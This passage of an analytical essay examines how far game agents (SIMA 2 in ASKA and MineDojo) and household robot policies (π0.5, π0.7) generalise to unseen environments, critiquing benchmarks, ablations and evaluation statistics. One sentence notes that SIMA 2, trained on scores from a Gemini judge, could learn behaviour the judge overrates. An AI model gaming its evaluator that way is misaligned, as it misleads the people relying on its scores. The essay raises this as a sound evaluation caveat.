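If one success in 15 attempts is enough to count a kind of task as completed, an agent with a 5% chance per attempt would complete about 27 of the 50, so completing 26 doesn't mean succeeding 52% of the time. The counts do show that the average success rate in MineDojo was at most 4% for SIMA 1 and between 10% and 52% for SIMA 2. The Decoder reported success rates in the new games of 15 to 30% for SIMA 1 and 45 to 75% for SIMA 2, but the range for SIMA 1 can't be right for MineDojo.

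The SIMA Team think SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but they caution against direct comparison. The people attempted only a subset of the tasks, and they more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agents more often failed because they explored badly.

### Many changes between two agents

SIMA 1 had pretrained image encoders but learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary of its gameplay annotations. SIMA 2's gameplay training was all in English, but it can also follow instructions in French or Mandarin, an ability that almost certainly comes from Gemini.

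The higher scores in *ASKA* and MineDojo are harder to attribute. Besides replacing the backbone, the team added *Space Engineers* as a training game, taught the agent to write out its reasoning, and trained it with reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have helped in a new game. Liu and colleagues' agents, for example, usually did better in new environments when they reasoned before each action. To isolate the effect of Gemini, the team would have to train another network on the same data in the same way, as VLM4VLA did with its robot policies.

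The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without any gameplay training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts, so a strong backbone is not enough to play these games. The team reports no untrained baseline for *ASKA* or MineDojo, so nobody can calculate SIMA 2's transfer gain there. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite would probably do badly in those games too, in which case most of SIMA 2's success in them came from practice in other games.

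This practice reduced the agent's general ability. In relative terms, the finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Flash-Lite on tests of programming, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. The team call the regression minor, but the drop in science seems too large for that description. Losing general knowledge could also make the agent worse at new games, if it relies on that knowledge there.

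### A famous game and a recent one

The web is full of *Minecraft* guides and videos, so Gemini has probably learned what the game's zombies look like and what a player needs to make a pickaxe. Success in MineDojo shows that SIMA 2 can turn such knowledge into key presses in a game it has never practised. The result is weaker evidence that the agent can work out the rules of a game absent from its training data.

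The team chose *ASKA* partly because it is recent. It has been on sale, in early access, only since June 2024. Gemini's training data probably contains much less about it, but a model from 2025 could still have been trained on guides to the game. The team don't report Gemini's knowledge of *ASKA*, which they could have tested by asking it how to progress, as Ashok and colleagues did with official and fan-made *Pokémon* games.

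*ASKA*'s gameplay, however, is close to that of the training games. One of them, *Valheim*, is also a survival game about Vikings, and the team acknowledge that *ASKA* shares gathering, crafting, building and combat with the games SIMA 2 practised. *Minecraft* also shares many of these activities, but its blocky graphics look less like those of the training games. The team suspect that SIMA 1 did so badly in *Minecraft* because of this visual difference and its lack of knowledge about the game. Success in both games is better evidence of generalisation than success in either alone, because they are unfamiliar in different ways, but neither game is new to both the backbone and the gameplay training.

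### Trials without a success rate

The team also tried SIMA 2 in settings less like those it was trained in, without measuring how often it succeeded. In *The Gunk*, the player cleans up a polluted planet with a suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to keep the mouse button pressed.

A person gave the agent instructions throughout, so the trial shows that it could carry out unfamiliar actions, but not that it could progress through the story alone. The team stopped the trial at a checkpoint and thinks the agent could have gone further.

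Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, is a neural network that generates a world from a text description or a picture and updates it as the player moves. The team used it to create photorealistic cities and landscapes, where SIMA 2 walked to places and objects that a person named. These exact scenes can't have been in SIMA 2's training data, because Genie 3 had only just generated them. But Gemini must have been trained on many photographs of streets and forests, and walking uses the same keys as in the training games. The trials are promising for navigation but provide little information about tasks that require handling objects.

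### Practice in the new world

SIMA 2 can also keep learning after it enters a new game. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team then trains the agent on its own scored attempts, so this process tests adaptation rather than zero-shot performance.

The original SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*. After several rounds of practice, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of recordings by people with hours of experience in the game.

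The final scores may overstate how much the agent improved, because the same Gemini judge supplied the training scores and the agent could have learned behaviour that the judge overrates. The team had adjusted the judge to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but its scores may not match those preferences for behaviour the agent learned in training. Progress through the game is more convincing evidence. With a person giving instructions, the practised agent built a shelter within an hour of starting a new game and got much further than the original SIMA 2.

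The team let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and then tested it in natural ones. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The gains in natural scenes are zero-shot for the adapted agent, since it had not practised there. The change of environment was fairly small, though, because Genie 3 generated both kinds of scene and most of the tasks involved finding something.

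### A robot in three new homes

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops models for controlling robots, tested household robots in homes that were not in their training data (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). The robots had two arms, four cameras and a wheeled base. Their policy, π0.5, is built on a pretrained vision-language model. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then outputs a sequence of actions (an "action chunk") that covers one second of movement.

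The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots tidying and cleaning in about 100 homes. But in the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as stationary robot arms in other homes, robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web.

The main test took place in three real homes. The robot had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials per task in each home. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robot succeeded consistently in all three homes.

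Their score is roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earns about 50%. An average of 50% could mean that the robot always stops halfway, or that it finishes the task half the time and makes no progress otherwise. Three homes are also a small sample, however many trials the robot gets in each.

The homes differed from the training environments mainly in their layout, furniture and objects, while the robots and the kinds of task were the same. The homes were therefore closer to new levels of a familiar game than to *ASKA*, which had menus and mechanics that SIMA 2 had never practised.

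### From 3 to 104 training locations

For more detailed comparisons, Black and colleagues set up mock kitchens and bedrooms that were also absent from training. The robot scored similarly there and in the real homes. The researchers trained separate policies on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested each on the three tasks from the real homes and on making a bed.

All these policies trained on the same number of distinct samples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data without increasing the amount. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The studies that trained agents in environments written by language models did not hold the amount of data constant in this way.

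When trained on data from 104 locations, the policy did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes. Both policies did the same tasks in the same rooms, so this comparison avoids a problem with the generalisation gap, which compares one policy's scores in two sets of environments that may not be equally hard. The result suggests that working in an unfamiliar home reduced the robot's performance only slightly.

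A small drop in performance could still have gone undetected. In a related experiment, Black and colleagues ran ten trials on each of the four tasks. If scores vary by about 30 points from trial to trial, the standard error of the difference between two policies tested this way is about 7 points. More recordings from the test homes might also have raised the control's score, so that score is not an upper limit.

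Two further policies were trained only on the mobile robots' recordings, one on those from the 104 locations and the other on those from the test homes. Both did much worse than the full policy, so training on recordings from the test homes did not make up for the missing data from other robots and the web.

A hundred or so locations can't be compared directly with the thousands of levels that CoinRun agents needed, because those agents started from random weights and had no other data, and because a single home contains many different arrangements of objects.

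### Which data helped with unfamiliar objects

Black and colleagues also removed one data source at a time. Physical Intelligence's article *π0.5* (2025) gives the results of a test in which the robot had to move objects named in the instruction. The table shows success rates in percent for kinds of object that appeared in the robot training and kinds that didn't.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
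|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without laboratory robots | 67 | 49 |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Removing the web data lowered success with unfamiliar objects by 20 points but hardly affected success with familiar ones. Much of the loss came from choosing the wrong object. The robot went for the object named in the instruction 94% of the time when trained with the web data and 80% without it. This fits the idea that captions and questions about pictures teach a policy the names of things its robot has never handled. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference on whole cleaning tasks.

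These figures measure only the benefit of continuing to train on web data alongside the robot recordings. The web's total contribution is larger, because the policy without web data at this stage presumably still started from a vision-language model pretrained on such data. In a similar comparison in RT-2, the benefit of continuing to train on web data was 2 points for the model with 5 billion weights and 11 points for the one with 55 billion.

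Data from other robots mattered even more, and it helped with both kinds of object. The full policy did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, 94% against 83%. The unfamiliar objects were probably easier to grasp or put away, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how much novelty hurts performance. Comparisons within a column are more reliable because the objects stay the same.

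The company reports that the robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Its arm could also block the camera's view of a spill it was supposed to wipe. The policy sometimes chose its subtasks badly, opening and closing the same drawer several times while putting things away.

### π0.7 and unfamiliar tasks

The successor, π0.7, is designed for new tasks and new robots as well as new homes. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on a wider range of recordings, including failures and slow attempts. Imitating all of these equally would make the robot worse, so the prompt for each recording describes how well the attempt went, which can include its speed, a quality rating from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. During use, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes.

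The prompt can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. A separate network generates this picture from the robot's current view. Because that network was trained on large amounts of web data, it may help the policy with objects and situations missing from the robot recordings.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered. It also folded T-shirts on a robot for which the company that developed it had no laundry-folding data. According to The Decoder, the company reports an 80% success rate, about the same as that of experienced operators controlling this robot remotely and trying the task on it for the first time. π0.7 had already learned to fold laundry, but it had to transfer the skill to different arms, which is a larger step than moving a familiar robot to another home.

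A person can also talk π0.7 through a new task step by step, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues then fine-tune a second policy on the person's instructions, and this policy replaces the person in choosing the subtasks on later attempts. The coached attempt is evidence that the robot can combine movements it has already learned in a new way. The later attempts are not zero-shot, because the system has trained on instructions for that task.

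### Tests by people outside the company

The company's own researchers chose the homes, objects and scoring rules in all these tests of π0.5 and π0.7. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues compared π0.5 with their own method, APT, π0.5 succeeded in fewer than half of their real-world trials with unfamiliar objects. They had an interest in a good result for APT, and their tasks and equipment differed from the company's, so their result doesn't refute the 94% in the company's test, but it is a reason not to expect 94% elsewhere.

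In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of a service that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots. This could produce many more tests by people outside the company. But customers can also fine-tune the models on recordings they upload, and if a robot is fine-tuned on recordings from its owner's kitchen, that kitchen is no longer an unseen environment.

In *RoboArena* (2025), independent evaluators in different places choose their own tasks and scenes, compare two policies at a time and report which they preferred. The project collected more than 600 comparisons on real robots for seven general-purpose policies and combined them into a ranking. Its developers found this ranking more accurate than one from conventional tests at a single site.

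The Bradley–Terry model uses comparisons between pairs of policies to rank them all, including policies that were never compared directly. It gives each policy a strength, and policy A, with strength a, beats policy B, with strength b, with probability a/(a + b). If A beats B 75% of the time, A is three times as strong as B. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A is nine times as strong as C and should beat it 90% of the time.

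When evaluators choose the scenes, developers have a harder time preparing for the test, and the test covers far more rooms than one laboratory could build. But preferences only show how policies compare with each other. A policy can come first while failing most of its tasks if the others fail more often, so someone who wants to know whether a robot will work in their kitchen also needs its success rate. Seven policies form 21 possible pairs, so 600 comparisons spread evenly would give about 29 per pair. That is enough to tell a strong policy from a weak one, but not to show how either handles a particular kind of room.
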